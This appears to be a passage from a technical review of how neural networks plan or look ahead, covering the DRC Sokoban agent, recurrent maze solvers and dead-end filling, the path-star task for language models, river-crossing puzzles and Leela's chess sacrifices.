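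The network extends routes using kernels, small grids of parameters that it applies at every square. One kernel takes a high number in the "right" channel and raises the number on the next square to the right. Another does the same in reverse, which extends a route backwards from a target. Weaker kernels add turns, so a route tends to turn only when it cannot go straight on. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same kernels pass back along the route, erasing it and leaving room for an alternative. This resembles backtracking in an ordinary search program, which abandons a failed line and returns to an earlier choice.

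If two routes for a box conflict, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. The researchers tested this on a level with two equally good routes. Both appeared at first, but soon only one remained. When they cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

This bears on whether DRC searches or only looks ahead. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that it did not search. They had seen its plans change over time but found no sign that it held several plans at once or had a way to compare them. The later work found both. The comparison is crude, though, because the numbers on a route do not reflect its length, even though each step reduces the reward. The agent usually prefers the shorter route because it tends to connect first.

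In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that DRC is a mesa-optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues define the term. That conclusion is reasonable if the strength of a route counts as its score, but less clear if the network must predict each plan's outcome and compare the results. The evidence that DRC looks ahead is stronger, since its planned future moves determine its present one.

### What the growing delay can and cannot rule out

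If the corridor experiment had used only one length and reported only a solve rate, a high rate could have come from a learned rule such as "never push a box into the mouth of a corridor", and a low rate from the opposite rule. Under either rule, there is no reason for the number of thinking steps to depend on what is at the other end of the corridor.

A benefit from thinking steps at a single corridor length would be somewhat better evidence, but it too has simple explanations. The memory starts out blank, so the network might need a step or two before it works properly in any level. Alternatively, waiting might just make the agent less inclined to push the nearest box. Both explanations predict roughly the same delay for every corridor, but the observed delay grew with the distance to the second box, so neither explains the whole pattern well.

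Other explanations without search remain possible. The most serious is that information takes time to cross the board. A network that had learned the rule "do not block a corridor if there is an unfinished box inside" would need to detect the distant box before it could apply the rule at the entrance. Apart from the board-wide averages and maximum values, information moves at most one square per layer, or nine squares per move. A longer corridor could therefore delay the rule just as it delays a plan. The measured rate of about four squares per step is well below that limit, but a trained network may not pass on information as fast as it could.

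Longer corridors also differ in other ways. A corridor of 14 squares must bend to fit on an 8 × 8 board, and the kernels for turns are weaker than those for straight lines. Long winding corridors may also have been rare in training, and a network could take longer to settle on an answer for an unfamiliar board.

The Cutoff levels help with the first problem. There the researchers changed the agent's push by adding information about its future path and none about the distant box. This suggests the decision depends on the planned path, though the added pattern might instead have triggered a rule about keeping corridors open. A further test could put the distant box on its target from the start. Plugging the corridor would then be the right move, and an agent that had only learned to keep corridors clear would get it wrong.

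Even if the path is what matters, a network that spreads a path through a corridor is not necessarily searching, because the corridor has only one way through and the network can find the mistake by following it. To detect search, an experimenter could keep the corridor the same length and add side passages. A program that examines positions one at a time would need longer, while a network that extends all routes at once might not. Taufeeque and colleagues made a related comparison between the network and A*, a standard search algorithm that examines the most promising positions first. The levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions, but they were not the ones where A* had to examine more positions. This fits routes that spread in parallel, but they point out that the network could also be searching with a different heuristic from the one they gave A*.

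More thinking time does not always help, even when the route is simple. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger boards and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved every board up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had. In the 2025 paper, they made the kernels that extend routes 1.4 times stronger, and the agent solved a 40 × 40 level. The stronger kernels kept longer routes stable, which extra time had not done. Without this result, a tester might have concluded that the network was not planning on the larger boards at all.

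## Mazes with dead ends

Unlike a wrong push in Sokoban, which can make the puzzle unsolvable, a wrong turn in a maze usually wastes only the steps there and back. Mazes are easy to generate at any size, so researchers can train a network on small ones and test it on much larger ones. Success on the larger mazes suggests that the network works out the route but doesn't prove it, because a simple method can solve many mazes without considering any route.

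### A corridor that stops short of the exit

In the maze below, # is a wall, S is the start, E is the exit, and J is the junction where the agent first has to choose.

```
##########
##.......#
##.#####.#
#SJ....#E#
####.#####
##########
```

A greedy agent always moves to the neighbouring square with the smallest distance to the exit, counted as the number of rows plus the number of columns in between, ignoring walls. At J, it can go right (distance 5) or up (distance 7), so it goes right and follows the corridor to its end. There it is at distance 2, but a wall blocks the way to the exit and it can only step back to distance 3. From that square, the end of the corridor is again the neighbour with the smallest distance, so the agent moves back and forth between the two squares forever.

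The correct route goes up from J, along the top and down to the exit, and takes 11 steps from S. The distance rises to 8 in the top left corner before it falls. To recover from the dead end, the agent therefore has to move away from the exit. It also has to remember which junctions it has passed and which of their branches it has not tried. Suppose it goes back two squares to the most recent junction with an untried branch and takes the side passage there. This is also a dead end, so it returns to J. It has now lost 10 steps (four to the end of the corridor, two back, two in and out of the side passage, and two more to J) and will reach the exit after 21.

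With a map, the agent could look ahead from J without wasting any steps. But if it looks a fixed number of steps ahead and judges each route by how close it gets to the exit, it has to look nine steps ahead. The corridor comes within two squares of the exit after four steps, and the top route doesn't get closer than that until its ninth step. With a shorter search, the agent makes the same kind of horizon error as a chess program.

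### Two meanings of "deceptive"

This maze misleads an agent as it moves. A maze can also mislead a training procedure that rewards agents for finishing near the exit. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) studies this second kind of deception.

They used a simulated robot with six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that detected the rough direction of the goal. A small neural network turned these readings into steering and driving forces. An evolutionary method called NEAT produced the networks by testing a population of them, varying the ones with the highest scores, and gradually adding nodes and connections. In the standard version, a robot's score was its fitness,

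f = b − d

where d is its distance from the goal when time runs out and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. The alternative, novelty search, ignored the goal and rewarded robots for finishing where others had not:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the robot's final position, μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest final positions of other robots, past and present, and dist is the squared straight-line distance.

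In the small maze above, a robot that stops at the end of the corridor is 2 squares from the exit, and one that stops in the top left corner is about 6.3 squares away. With b = 10, their fitness scores are 8 and 3.7, so selection by fitness favours the robot in the dead end over the one that has covered part of the correct route. If all earlier robots also stopped in the dead end, a new robot that stops there gets a novelty score of 0, while one that stops in the corner gets 20.

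Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on two maps, with random selection as a control. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

| Map | Fitness | Novelty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 3 | 39 | 4 |

On the hard map, rewarding closeness to the goal was no more useful than selecting at random. But novelty search did poorly too when the researchers removed two outer walls, because robots could then reach new places just by driving out into the open. It succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for rewarding closeness to the goal.

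The experiment does not test whether the finished robot plans, because the maze misled the selection procedure, not the robot. The paper notes that the task "is not pathfinding". Each run used a single map, so a network could succeed with reactions to nearby walls that happened to suit that map, without identifying a side passage as a dead end. A failed run is no more informative, since selection may just have kept discarding networks that could have led to a good driver. Testing the robot itself would require putting it in a maze it had never seen.

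### Dead-end filling

A solver that sees the whole maze at once does not have to walk through it. Dead-end filling, for example, works in rounds. In each round, it closes every open square with only one open neighbour, except the start and the exit, until none are left. The numbers below show the round in which it closes each square.

```
##########
##.......#
##.#####.#
#SJ4321#E#
####1#####
##########
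```

The first round closes the end of the corridor and the side passage. The square before the end of the corridor now has only one open neighbour, so the second round closes it, and the process continues towards J. After the fourth round, J still has two open neighbours, S and the square above it, so the procedure stops with only the 11-step route open.

This procedure always works in a connected maze without loops. Closing a square with one open neighbour never cuts the route from the start to the exit, because a route through that square would have to enter and leave it through the same neighbour. The procedure also closes every square off the route. A maze without loops is a tree in the mathematical sense, and a tree of two or more squares has at least two ends (squares with one open neighbour). When no more squares can be closed, the only ends left are the start and the exit, and a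 tree with exactly two ends is a single path. This holds even if the start was not a dead end in the original maze.

Dead-end filling cannot choose between two routes that form a loop. Removing the wall between the corridor and the exit creates two routes, one of 7 steps and one of 11. The procedure closes the side passage and then stops, because every square on a loop has at least two open neighbours, so both routes stay open. Breadth-first search, which spreads out from the start one step at a time and records how it reached each square, would find the 7-step route.

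Dead-end filling is better described as a rule for eliminating squares than as look-ahead. It never considers a move or compares two routes. It repeats one local rule until only the route is left, and it uses the position of the exit only to avoid closing it. It does resemble look-ahead in that a closed square means nothing beyond it leads to the exit. The information also travels backwards from the dead end to the junction, much as planned routes grow backwards from targets in the Sokoban network.

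### Solving larger mazes by running for longer

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained networks to take a picture of a maze and mark the pixels on the route. Because these networks do not move through the maze, a dead end is a trap only in that they must leave it unmarked. They apply the same four layers repeatedly, so experimenters can run them for more iterations after training.

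The training set had 50,000 mazes of size 9 × 9, counting walls as well as passages, and the test set had 10,000 of size 13 × 13. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the whole route exactly. Recurrent networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes, and over 70% when run for five more iterations. Ordinary networks, which have separate parameters for each layer, did worse at every depth tested. At 44 layers, they solved 22.5% of the larger mazes, while recurrent networks of the same depth solved 29.7%.

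But running such a network for too many iterations could ruin its answer. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2022) calls this overthinking and introduces two changes to prevent it. The first, recall, gives the network the picture of the maze again at every iteration. The second, progressive loss, starts some of the training from a partly finished internal state and trains the network to improve on it. This discourages the network from learning steps that work only at a particular iteration.

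With both changes, networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes with at most 30 iterations solved an average of 97% of 59 × 59 mazes. Without progressive loss the average was 83%, and without recall the networks failed at that size. On 100 mazes of size 201 × 201, the success rate was 74%, and 20 of the 26 failures had only one wrong pixel. Bansal and colleagues also show an 801 × 801 maze that a network solved with 20,000 iterations.

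They then replaced the network's internal state with zeros after 50 iterations on a 13 × 13 maze, and the network found the route again. When they swapped in the state from a different maze, it returned to solving the maze in the input image. The network had therefore learned a procedure that can make progress from almost any state, rather than only memorizing small mazes.

The larger mazes needed more iterations, just as harder Sokoban levels needed more thinking steps. But dead-end filling also takes longer on a larger maze, because it closes a long dead end one square at a time, so the extra iterations are not evidence that the network follows routes.

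### Changing the start and adding loops

*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a research note written at FAR AI, examines how such a network solves a maze. The author trained a network of Bansal and colleagues' design, then plotted its output over 40 iterations on a 33 × 33 maze. On the author's reading, the network marks the start and exit as part of the route and the dead ends as not part of it, then spreads these marks along the corridors. The marks stop at a junction until all but one of its branches have filled in. The author later recognised this as dead-end filling. The result relies on pictures of a single maze. FAR AI's work on the Sokoban network grew out of this project.

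*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on a large scale, using DT-Net, a trained network released by Bansal and colleagues, and PI-Net, a related one from another group. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99 × 99. But in all the training mazes and earlier tests, the start had exactly one open neighbour and there were no loops. The researchers varied both features.

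When the start could be anywhere, DT-Net's accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and PI-Net's fell to 94%. More iterations did not help, and accuracy was lower when the start had more open neighbours. Loops reduced accuracy far more, and it dropped quickly as their number increased. Running DT-Net for more than 30 iterations made no difference, which suggests that the failures were not horizon errors.

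In its wrong answers, DT-Net left the loops marked, as dead-end filling would. Knutson and colleagues compared the two on 143,000 mazes of different sizes and with different numbers of loops, and the outputs agreed 98.8% of the time. The shared mistakes are the important part of this result. In a maze without loops there is only one route, so all correct methods give the same answer and agreement says little about how the network found it. A program that followed routes could also fail on loops, for example by going round in circles, but it would have no particular reason to mark the whole loop. (Loops also cause trouble for Go networks, which misjudge groups of stones that circle round and join up.)

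The failures with other starting positions show that the network does not exactly match dead-end filling, which would have solved those mazes. The FAR AI note suggests a possible reason. If the network spreads a "part of the route" mark outwards from the start, extra openings could send the mark down the wrong corridors. This would fit the drop in accuracy as the number of openings rises. However, the explanation is only a guess, because Knutson and colleagues found no clear pattern in the wrong answers. Some were off by a pixel or two, while others lacked large parts of the route.

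Solving larger mazes shows that a network has learned a procedure that scales, but not that the procedure looks ahead. A larger maze is harder both for a program that follows routes and for one that fills dead ends, but either can solve it if it runs for long enough. Adding one loop to a maze distinguishes the two programs better than making the maze a hundred times larger.

### Retrained networks and an 18-parameter solver

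Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on 9 × 9 mazes with loops. Opening each wall with a probability of only 1% raised overall accuracy sharply, which suggests that the networks had learned a different procedure. But they were worse at solving mazes larger than those in training, and the researchers could not match the networks' answers to any known algorithm. These networks may compare routes, but better scores on mazes with loops are not enough to show that they do.

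DT-Net's internal computation also seems more complicated than its output suggests. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) records when each pixel's answer changes for the last time. The last change came after an average of 6.2 iterations in 9 × 9 mazes and 19.7 in 33 × 33 mazes. When the experimenters froze each pixel's internal state at that moment, the network no longer solved any maze, even at 9 × 9, where it normally solves them all. In textbook dead-end filling, freezing a square after its last change would do no harm, because its state is only "open" or "closed". The network evidently stores more than that at each pixel, or keeps adjusting the pixel's internal state after the answer has settled. The test covered only one trained network and 32 mazes of each size.

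Newer networks are no easier to interpret. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) studied a recurrent network with 27 million parameters on 30 × 30 mazes. The network's answer changed little after the first of its repeated updates. Probes could predict from its internal state whether the marked path was valid. But removing the directions the probes used had about the same effect as removing random ones, so the network may not use the information in that form.

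A much smaller model can do the same task. Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models*, trained a model with 18 parameters on solved 30 × 30 mazes, each with a single route. The model assigns a number, called an energy, to every possible marking of the maze. It starts with all open squares marked and changes one square at a time to lower the energy. Suppose keeping a square marked adds 1.5 to the energy, less 1 for each marked neighbour. The model then unmarks a square with one marked neighbour, because keeping it marked would add 0.5, and keeps a square with two, because that lowers the energy by 0.5. This is dead-end filling, and the learned parameters describe the same kind of rule.

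The model solved every test maze after 0.13 seconds of training. Seven recurrent networks with about 60,000 to 27 million parameters averaged between 40% and 99.2% on the same test. Hoover and colleagues therefore caution against using such mazes to judge whether a recurrent method will scale to harder reasoning. They had to add hidden variables to the model for Maze-Hard, a more difficult set of mazes, nearly all of which it then solved.

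## Language models and the first step that needs look-ahead

A language model writes its answer one token (a word, part of a word or a number) at a time. To choose each token, it runs everything written so far through its network once, called a forward pass. If the first token of the answer depends on later ones, the model has to look ahead within a single pass or write out intermediate steps before it answers. These are different abilities, so a test of planning has to distinguish between them.

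Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed the path-star task to test the first ability. The task uses a graph (a set of nodes joined by edges) in which d arms of equal length lead out from a central node. The model has to give the path from the centre to a named end node.

### A star with five arms

Here is a small star with d = 5, whose centre is node 7:

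```
7 → 12 → 40 → 3
7 → 25 → 9  → 31
7 → 18 → 66 → 52
7 → 80 → 5  → 44
7 → 61 → 23 → 90
```

The model does not see this layout. It gets the 15 edges in random order, followed by the start and the goal:

```
66→52   7→80   12→40   7→25   9→31
7→61    5→44   18→66   23→90  7→12
40→3    7→18   80→5    25→9   61→23
start 7, goal 52
```

The correct answer is 7, 18, 66, 52. Five edges start at 7 and none of them leads directly to 52, so the model has to use edges further out to choose between them. The easiest way is to work backwards from 52. The only edge into 52 comes from 66, the only edge into 66 comes from 18, and 18 is next to 7. A model that cannot use these edges can only guess the first step, with a one in five chance of being right.

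After 18, the model needs no more look-ahead. Only one edge starts at 18 and only one at 66, so it can copy the rest of the path from the list. If it wrongly guesses 61 first, it continues to 23 and 90 in the same way and produces a valid path to the wrong end.

The five first steps look equally good, so this is not quite a trap as defined earlier, where a wrong step looks better than the right one. Because every graph also has new random labels, a rule of thumb about the first step alone cannot beat 20% accuracy.

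### How training hides the difficulty

Most language models learn by next-token prediction. The training procedure takes a correct answer and has the model predict each token from the correct tokens before it, a method called teacher forcing. For the star above, training reduces the loss

−log p(18 | graph, 7) − log p(66 | graph, 7, 18) − log p(52 | graph, 7, 18, 66)

The model can bring the second and third terms close to zero by finding the edge that starts at the last node and copying the node at its other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. The shortcut leaves only the first term, which is log 5, or about 1.61, if the model assigns equal probability to the five arms.

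To reduce this term without memorising the training graphs, the model must learn to trace the arm back from the goal. That takes several lookups in a row, and one wrong lookup ruins the answer, so learning only some of them brings no improvement. If there are ten candidate operations for each of four lookups, training has to find the one combination in 10,000 that works. This argument assumes that training has to find each lookup separately. If the network applied the same operation every time, there would be only ten possibilities, as the paper acknowledges.

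The experiments used GPT-2 Large, which had already been trained on ordinary text, and two smaller models trained from scratch, GPT-Mini and Mamba. GPT-Mini is a transformer, like most language models, while Mamba has a different architecture. Each model trained on 200,000 graphs. The table shows how often each model got the whole path right on new graphs with five arms of four nodes each.

| Training method | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
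|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| Path written in reverse | 100% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Correct prefix hidden | 0% | 99.0% | 0% |

With standard training, all three models were guessing. To check that they had learned the shortcut, the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first node. The models followed the arm starting at that node to its end at least 99.5% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

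Writing the path in reverse removes the difficult choice, because only one edge leads into each node on the way back. Hiding the prefix means replacing the correct earlier nodes with dummy symbols, which makes copying impossible. With the prefix hidden, GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as expected if it was working backwards. The two smaller models failed completely, so hiding the prefix does not always help.

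In another experiment, GPT-2 Large had to predict only the first node, with the rest of the path removed from training, and its accuracy was 18.9%. The first step is therefore hard to learn even without the shortcut. The other nodes on the path could have helped the model learn the first step in stages, but the shortcut lets it predict them without learning anything about the goal.

### Objective, task format or architecture

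Bachmann and Nagarajan blame the training objective and suspect that it causes similar problems in other tasks, such as writing stories with a planned ending. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, support the claim about the training objective. They trained models to predict several future tokens at once, though the models still wrote one token at a time when tested. On stars with two arms, training models to predict one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%.

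They also tested trees that branch at every node, where copying the next node from the list doesn't work. Standard training now improved with more data, but multi-token training still did better in most settings, so blocking the shortcut explains only part of the benefit. Their analysis of a two-layer network suggests that the extra prediction also trains the first layer to find the goal, and the second layer can then find the node before it. The benefit varied between tasks. Accuracy rose from 10% to 87% in 3-SAT, where the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, but only from 60% to 65% in Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle.

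Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, instead argues that models fail the original task because, as set up, it offers no easier versions to learn from. Several small changes made the task learnable with ordinary next-token prediction. One was naming a random node on the arm as the goal during training, rather than always the last. In the star above, a model asked for the path to 66 needs only one backward lookup, which is a step towards finding 52. Mixing arms of different lengths also worked, as did training on certain branching trees and then testing on stars. But each method stopped working as the stars grew, and none of the stars had more than five arms or 15 nodes per arm.

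Frydenlund also had models write out the first and last node of every arm before giving the path. Listing these nodes requires no choice between arms, yet only 4 of 80 training runs learned the task. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing an arm, not planning. In this report's terms, though, following an arm to its end to choose the first step is look-ahead. The result suggests that the models have trouble looking ahead along even one arm, before they have to compare arms.

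According to *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), next-token training can teach the first step if the network has already memorised the graph rather than reading it from the prompt.

A third explanation is the left-to-right architecture. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compares left-to-right models with diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and can fill in its parts in any order. Both learned the task, but as the graphs grew, the left-to-right models needed far more examples. The diffusion models filled in the path from the goal back to the centre. By the time they reached the first step, the node after it was already in place, so their success is not evidence of look-ahead within one pass.

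Two further tests confirmed that the order of writing caused the gap. Both kinds of model needed about the same number of examples when they wrote the path in reverse. The same was true when they had to give only the first node, because the diffusion models could no longer write the later nodes first. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) found the same weakness on stars with five arms. Only some of its diffusion models beat guessing, and making them write in blocks from left to right made the first step a guess again.

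The three explanations are compatible. Frydenlund's earlier paper, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), proved that a left-to-right transformer can represent the solution, so the dispute is about what makes the solution hard to learn. A model that scores 20% has not learned to look ahead on this task, but the same architecture might learn to do so with different training.

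### Searching a graph in one pass

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on more varied graphs. Given an acyclic graph, a start node and a goal node, the network had to name the next node on a path to the goal. They measured a graph's difficulty by its lookahead, roughly the number of steps the network had to search to tell the right branch from a wrong one.

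The choice of training graphs made a large difference. Random graphs rarely need more than one or two steps of lookahead, and a network trained on them did poorly on graphs that needed five. The researchers then built a balanced set, in which every lookahead distance was equally common and simple heuristics did not help. After training on 883 million examples, a six-layer network was almost perfect on graphs with up to 41 nodes and lookaheads of up to 20.

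They also tried to work out how the network did this. They changed its attention weights, which control how much information passes between positions in the input, one by one and recorded which changes affected the answer. In almost all the examples they examined, the network was merging paths. For each node, it stores a set of nodes that can be reached from it, and each layer joins these sets. Suppose a graph contains the chain a → b → c → d → e, and the network has already stored each node's direct successor. After one merge, it has also stored that a leads to c and c leads to e, and after the next, that a leads to e. The distance covered can therefore double with each layer, so a path of eight steps needs only three merges.

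This is a form of learned search, because the network computes where several branches lead and uses the result to choose a move. Like the Sokoban network, it extends many routes in parallel. But a network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 succeeded at 13 and 14 and no further. Larger graphs also made the method much harder to learn, and larger networks did not help. These limits appeared under favourable conditions, since the main experiments let every position in the input draw on every other, whereas in a typical language model each token can draw only on earlier ones.

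Training examples that are too difficult for a network can teach it a heuristic. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied simplified transformers that had to decide whether two nodes were connected. They proved that a network with L layers can handle graphs up to 3^L steps across, which is nine steps for two layers. Training on graphs within this limit taught the network a correct procedure, while graphs beyond it pushed the network towards a heuristic based on how many edges each node had. A network may therefore fail a hard test because its training examples were too difficult for it.

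### How many steps a model can plan without writing them

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) explain why Saparov and colleagues found much more look-ahead than Bachmann and Nagarajan did. Saparov's balanced training set mixed short and long problems, so a network could learn a short search and extend it. Xu and colleagues removed this help by training each model on star graphs with arms of a single length and asking only for the first node.

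The table shows the longest arms, counted in nodes beyond the centre, on which models beat guessing.

| Model and method | Longest arm |
|---|---|
| Small transformer, trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, given solved examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Best fine-tuned models, tested on longer arms than in training | 8 |
| Models trained to write out the steps | 20 (the longest tried) |

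GPT-5.4 had its written reasoning switched off for this test. The researchers could not fine-tune it, so its result of 7 is a lower bound on what it might learn. A model passed if it was reliably better than chance for at least one number of arms, which is a low bar.

Larger models handled extra arms much better than longer arms. The small transformer failed on ten arms of three nodes. Qwen 2.5-7B solved these perfectly but failed on arms of four nodes, even when there were only two. No model fine-tuned on arms of six, seven or eight nodes learned to search them from the final answer alone, but some models trained on shorter arms could carry out these longer searches.

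The wrong answers also show how the models worked. On arms longer than those in training, the models often named a node on the correct arm that was too far from the centre, such as 66 instead of 18 in the star above. Such nodes accounted for 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors. We would expect these errors from a model that traces the arm back from the goal and stops too soon, much like the horizon effect in a chess program. A model that was guessing would instead name a neighbour of the centre on any of the arms.

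Attention patterns in the small transformer support this explanation. On stars with three or more arms, its attention concentrated on the edges between the goal and the centre when it succeeded, and spread evenly over the arms when it failed.

Tests on ordinary language also find only short look-ahead, but they are harder to interpret. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) asked Qwen 3 models to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun that follows. Only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes to predict upcoming tokens from a model's internal state as it wrote out its reasoning. Except in tasks where the reasoning followed a very regular pattern, the correct token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the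 time only up to two steps ahead. These probe results are weak evidence for or against planning, because a probe can predict a common phrase the model did not plan or miss a plan that could be worded in many ways.

### Searching in written text

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving its answer. On the star above, it could write that 52 comes from 66 and 66 from 18, and then answer 18. Each forward pass needs only one lookup, because the text stores the earlier results. The model can also follow the arm through 61, find that it ends at 90, and try another arm. This detour adds only a few tokens, and it happens before the model commits to the first step of its answer, which it cannot undo.

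The 20-node result shows how much this can help. Xu and colleagues' models learned to write out the path backwards in only 20 training updates. Saparov and colleagues found written search less effective. Their small transformers had to continue a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then backs up to try another, and the models still struggled as the graphs grew. Tracing the path back from the goal in a star graph is easier because it never reaches a dead end.

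Models can also learn to search in several steps without worked examples. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for a transformer agent that searches interactively and receives a reward only at the end. But the agent can learn from the reward only if it sometimes succeeds. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) used star graphs with ten arms of length ten, on which its starting model never earned a reward, and existing training methods failed.

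When a reasoning model avoids a trap, the result applies to the network combined with its written reasoning, just as AlphaZero's results with search apply to its network and tree search combined. To find out what the network can do in one pass, a tester has to make it answer immediately, as Xu and colleagues did.

### River crossing: bringing people back

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models increasingly hard puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. In one puzzle, river crossing, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The boat cannot cross empty, so someone has to bring it back for the next trip.

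Take three pairs and a boat for two. The actors are a, b and c, and their agents are A, B and C.

| Crossing | Who is in the boat | On the far bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and b go over | a, b |
| 2 | b comes back | a |
| 3 | b and c go over | a, b, c |
| 4 | c comes back | a, b |
| 5 | A and B go over | a, b, A, B |
| 6 | a and A come back | b, B |

After the fifth crossing, four of the six people are across. A greedy solver would send only one person back with the boat, to keep three across, but every choice breaks the rule. If A goes back, for example, a is left with B. If a goes back, a joins C without A. So two people have to return. A and B could go together, but this would only undo the fifth crossing. The solver must instead bring back an actor with their own agent, which leaves two people across. Another five crossings then complete the puzzle, for a total of 11.

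This step tests whether a solver can check the rule and whether it can choose between legal moves. It can reject the greedy move by checking the rule once, without looking further ahead. But the rule allows two return trips, A with B or A with a, and each leaves two people across. To choose between them, the solver has to remember earlier positions or consider later ones. Going back and forth between two legal positions is therefore better evidence of missing look-ahead than an illegal move, which is evidence of poor rule-checking.

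Shojaee and colleagues reported that most models' performance collapsed from three pairs onwards. However, their test included puzzles with more than five pairs, which cannot be solved with a boat for three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general limit as 2k − 1 pairs for a boat that holds k people, where k is 2 or 3. Shojaee and colleagues accepted that the unsolvable cases should not count, but replied that most of the failures began at three pairs. This is a good answer, since the solution above shows that three pairs can cross even with a boat for two.

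Another objection is that some answers were too long for the models to write. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) estimates the answer length for puzzles that need 2^N − 1 moves, as the Tower of Hanoi does with N disks. It assumes ten tokens per move (an earlier version mistakenly said five). If a model repeats the full list of moves at every step, a solution of M moves takes about 5M² tokens. For ten disks, M is 1,023, so the model would write about 5.2 million tokens, compared with about 10,000 if it listed the moves once. A model that stops early on such a puzzle may have run out of space. But the same calculation gives at most about 660 tokens for the 11 crossings, so answer length does not explain the failures with three pairs.

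Shojaee and colleagues also gave models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi and for a second puzzle, Checker Jumping. The models did no better and failed at about the same sizes. Since they did not have to find a plan, at least part of their trouble on these puzzles was carrying out a long series of steps correctly. The same could be true of river crossing, where one illegal move makes the whole answer wrong. A more direct test of look-ahead would be to give a model the position after the fifth crossing and ask only for the next move. The published scores are also limited to models available by June 2025 and may not hold for later ones.

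## Chess sacrifices: evidence of look-ahead inside a network

In one of the chess puzzles that Jenner and colleagues studied, White can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black must capture the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate.

A knight is worth 3 points, so a program that counts material and searches two half-moves scores this sacrifice at −3 and rejects it, while one that searches three half-moves finds the mate. The trap is to keep the knight safe, which looks better in the short term but gives up a forced win.

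A network that gives up the knight has avoided the trap, but it may only have learned that such sacrifices tend to work. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked inside the network, Leela, for signs of the rook's move to h4. If Leela gives up the knight because of the mate, its activations should contain information about that rook move, and its choice of first move should depend on that information.

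### Puzzle scores without external search

A few months earlier, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, had shown how well a network can solve chess puzzles without external search. They used Stockfish 16 to make 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million games. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. The network scores every legal move, and a program plays the one with the highest score.

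The table compares this network with AlphaZero and Leela on 10,000 puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if the system found every move of the solution.

| System | No external search | 400 visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | 95.4% | not applicable |
| AlphaZero (policy network when alone) | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| Leela (policy network when alone) | 88.6% | 99.6% |

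The transformer thus did about as well as AlphaZero with search. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it had not memorised the answers. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that a transformer can learn an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based method of estimating values.

However, the scores show only that the network's estimates are close to Stockfish's, not that it computes them in a similar way. Stockfish searched each move for up to 50 milliseconds before giving its estimate. The network may therefore resemble the greedy agent with exact values, with Stockfish having done all the look-ahead while the researchers were preparing the data. The same doubt applies to Leela, because the version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from an earlier model's search results.

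### Filtering puzzles with a weaker network

To study look-ahead, Jenner and colleagues needed positions that heuristics would probably misjudge. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning first move and a solution that lists the best moves for both sides. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- A small network with 390,000 parameters, compared with Leela's 109 million, gave none of the player's moves in the solution a probability above 10%.
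- Leela's policy network gave every one of those moves a probability of at least 50%.
- The small network gave the opponent's first reply a probability of at least 50%, which favours puzzles where the reply is forced.

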